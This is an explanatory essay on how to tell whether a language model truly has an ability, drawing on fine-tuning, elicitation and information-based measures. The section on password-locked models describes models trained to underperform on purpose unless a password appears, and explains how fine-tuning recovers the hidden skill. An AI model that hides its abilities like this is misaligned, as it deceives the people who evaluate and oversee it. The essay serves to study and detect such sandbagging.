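Some of the gain from fine-tuning can reflect a real skill. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) trained models with one to two billion weights on Italian medical tasks and tested them on six datasets left out of training. The trained models still improved over their original versions with solved examples in the prompt, but by considerably less than on the datasets used in training.

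### Class frequencies and output format

A fine-tuned model can score higher by learning how common each class is. Suppose a bank sorts messages into "arrival" and "lost card", and nine in ten are about cards that have not arrived. If a message is three times as likely to come from someone who has lost a card as from someone waiting for one, the odds still favour "arrival" by 9 to 3, a probability of 75%. A classifier trained on the bank's messages can learn to choose "arrival", while a prompted model given only the two class names may choose "lost card" even though it interprets the message just as well.

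The emotion study weighted its training examples so that rare emotions counted as much as common ones, which should remove most of the benefit of learning how common each emotion is. The encoders still led the best zero-shot systems by 17 to 22 points on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts, so class frequencies are unlikely to explain that gap.

The same study tested the effect of output format by comparing two models that share a base. Qwen3.5-2B, a general model trained to follow instructions, averaged 0.571 on the emotion datasets. Strands Decider 2B, which adds a small set of weights trained to choose among options, averaged 0.669. Only six of Qwen's 50,532 answers were unusable, and reading its choice from the label probabilities left its score almost unchanged. Output format therefore can't explain the ten-point gap, which must come from the extra training.

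That result doesn't show whether the extra training brought out an ability the base model already had or taught it a new one. It may have taught a new one, since part of the training consisted of imitating a model twice the size.

### Abilities that prompts did not show

Testing whether fine-tuning can reveal an existing ability requires a model that has the ability but does not show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a model with about 7 billion weights to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning the locked model on good solutions.

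Training on a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in writing programs and solving mathematics problems. Training on one kind of problem also recovered hidden performance on others. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a worked solution.

Classification labels are as short as exam answers, so a model that needs several hundred labelled messages to do well may have had the ability before it saw them. Šuppa and Kopčan's experiments used 500 labels, and the resulting gains cannot by themselves show that the models learned anything new about the texts.

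Greenblatt and colleagues also say that a model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. In a test of translating French words, for example, the prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but could not include a French dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because somebody may yet find a better prompt. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, point out that people have discovered unexpected abilities in models long after their release.

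The experiment shows that a few examples can reveal an ability, but not that this works for every ability. The locked models had just been trained to hide the ability, and undoing that training may be easier than bringing out an ability that has never been connected to a prompt.

### Training without any correct labels

If a model improves after training on labels that nobody supplied, the labels cannot have taught it the task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that the models had produced themselves. They judged a set of labels by two properties, combined in one score:

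score = α × Σ log P(label of item *i*, given all the other labelled items) − number of contradictions.

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that all the labels follow one idea. The second term penalises labels that break a simple rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same question as true. It also stops the method from giving every item the same label. α sets the balance between the sum and this penalty.

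The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally when it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then used the labels as solved examples in a prompt or as training data.

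With zero-shot prompts, Llama 3 models without instruction training often did no better than guessing when judging whether answers were true, whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and which of two replies was more helpful. After training on their own labels, they did as well on truth and maths as models trained on the correct labels, and better on helpfulness than models trained on human annotators' labels.

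The near-chance scores would have looked like strong evidence that the models could not do these tasks. Contamination could explain some of the success, since two of the datasets are well-known public tests. But it would not make the original inference sound, because the models still had something that the zero-shot scores did not show.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method should fail. In each pair of poems, the preferred one was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but the models were told only to choose the better poem. Llama 3 70B did no better than guessing, even after this training. It could surely have found the word "sun" if the prompt had asked for it, but it lacked the information that someone liked poems about the sun. Prompts also leave out annotators' unstated conventions.

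### Measuring how much a model had to learn

The number of labels is a crude measure of how much a model learned from training, because some labels are much more predictable than others. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose counting bits of information instead, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A label to which the model gives probability *p* counts as −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit at a probability of one half, two bits at a quarter, and zero if the model is certain of the right label.

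The calculation follows the model through its training:

1. Before any training, compute the cost of the first label.
2. Train on that example, then compute the cost of the second label with the updated model.
3. Go through all *n* examples in this way and add up the costs.
4. Finish the training and measure the average cost per label on new test items.
5. Multiply that average by *n* and subtract it from the total.

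In symbols, with p_{i−1} for the probability that the model gives after training on the first i − 1 examples,

excess description length = Σ −log₂ p_{i−1}(label *i*) − *n* × average test cost.

The first term is the model's total surprisal during its first pass through the data. The second subtracts the surprisal that would remain on new items. The difference is the information that the model took from the labels and can use elsewhere.

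A toy case has an ideal learner and 100 texts, each with one of two labels. In all three versions of the case, the model starts by giving each label a probability of one half, so it is no more accurate than guessing. In the first version, it can already tell angry texts from calm ones and only has to learn which kind the researcher calls "1". It learns this from the first example and can then predict the other 99 labels with certainty. In the second, the labels follow 100 unrelated rules, one for each topic, and each training text reveals one rule. In the third, the labels are random.

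| What the labels follow | Cost during training | Test cost × 100 | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distinction the model already makes | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 100 separate rules | 100 bits | 0 bits | 100 bits |
| Nothing (random labels) | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |

The model goes from guessing to perfect accuracy whether it learns one distinction or 100 rules, so the scores before and after training are the same in both cases. However, training supplies one bit of information in the first case and 100 bits in the second. In the terms that Donoway and colleagues use, training elicited an ability the model already had in the first case and taught it a new one in the second.

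*Bits That Count* measured the quantity in real models on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Eliciting an ability the model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited the information by training only a few of a model's weights. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 weights can hold no more than about 200 characters of plain text, which leaves little room for a complicated new skill.

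The measure is less useful for showing that an ability was missing, because it counts all the information the labels supplied, whatever it was about. The 100 rules in the toy case could be the conventions of a bank's annotators, which a model would still have to learn even if it understood every message. Needing many bits therefore does not show that the ability was missing, although a large improvement from very few bits is good evidence that it was already there. The result also depends on the training settings, and learning the answer format adds bits early on. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer.

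### High scores without the ability

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with an ability because it scored well. Prompted and fine-tuned models can both reach a high score by using a shortcut. A classifier that chose the label "lost card" whenever a message contained the word "lost" would label many messages to a bank correctly, but it would mislabel one from a customer who has found a lost card and wants to use it again. If the test set has few such messages, these errors will barely lower the classifier's score.

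Researchers can write test items on which the shortcut fails. A well-known example is HANS, which pairs sentences that share words but not meaning, and *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes how researchers have kept building harder tests as models mastered the old ones. The emotion encoders' losses on other datasets are a milder warning, because their high scores partly reflected one set of annotators and one source of texts. For a prompted model, the main danger is that the test items were in its training data.

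How widely a model's method works is better evidence of ability than how closely it resembles a human method. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition that people do not use. The first model fails on any sum missing from its table, while the second can add new numbers, so its method is not a shortcut just because it is unfamiliar.

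### When does failure count as evidence of absence?

Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when models with the ability rarely fail it. Suppose that, with one ordinary prompt, 40% of models with the ability fail, as do 95% of models without it (the other 5% pass by luck or a shortcut). If a model was equally likely to have or lack the ability before the test, a failure raises the probability that it lacks the ability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. If a stronger method reduces the 40% to 10% and leaves the 95% unchanged, a failure raises that probability to about 90%.

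Researchers can measure how often a method misses existing abilities only if they know which abilities the models have. They can ensure this by deliberately hiding an ability in a model, then checking whether the method finds it. Such experiments also show when fine-tuning is a poor test. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on solutions that were often wrong, they recovered less of the hidden ability, however many solutions they used.

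Failures on paraphrases of one prompt add little evidence that a model lacks an ability, since all the paraphrases may omit the same convention. The evidence is stronger if the model also fails in attempts that remove different obstacles: putting guidelines in the prompt, giving the model more room to reason, accepting any clear answer when scoring, and fine-tuning on a few hundred good labels. It also helps to check that people can label the items using the same guidelines, and that the model succeeds at an easier task in the same format.

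The failure of one DeepSeek model in Santali comes closest to this standard among the results described so far. Even after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it, the model identified topics no better than it would have by always choosing the most common one. The same procedure worked in Kazakh, so neither the topics nor the answer format was the obstacle. Gemma 2 learned the task in Santali from the same training data, so the labels contained enough to learn from. DeepSeek did better when the prompt included a translated sentence, but the translation supplied the knowledge the model lacked.

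This is good evidence that the DeepSeek model cannot process Santali well enough to recognise topics. It is not conclusive, because Li and colleagues trained only a small set of scaling factors, and training all the weights might have worked better. Most of the other low scores come from one or a few prompts on tasks with unstated conventions, so they are much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.
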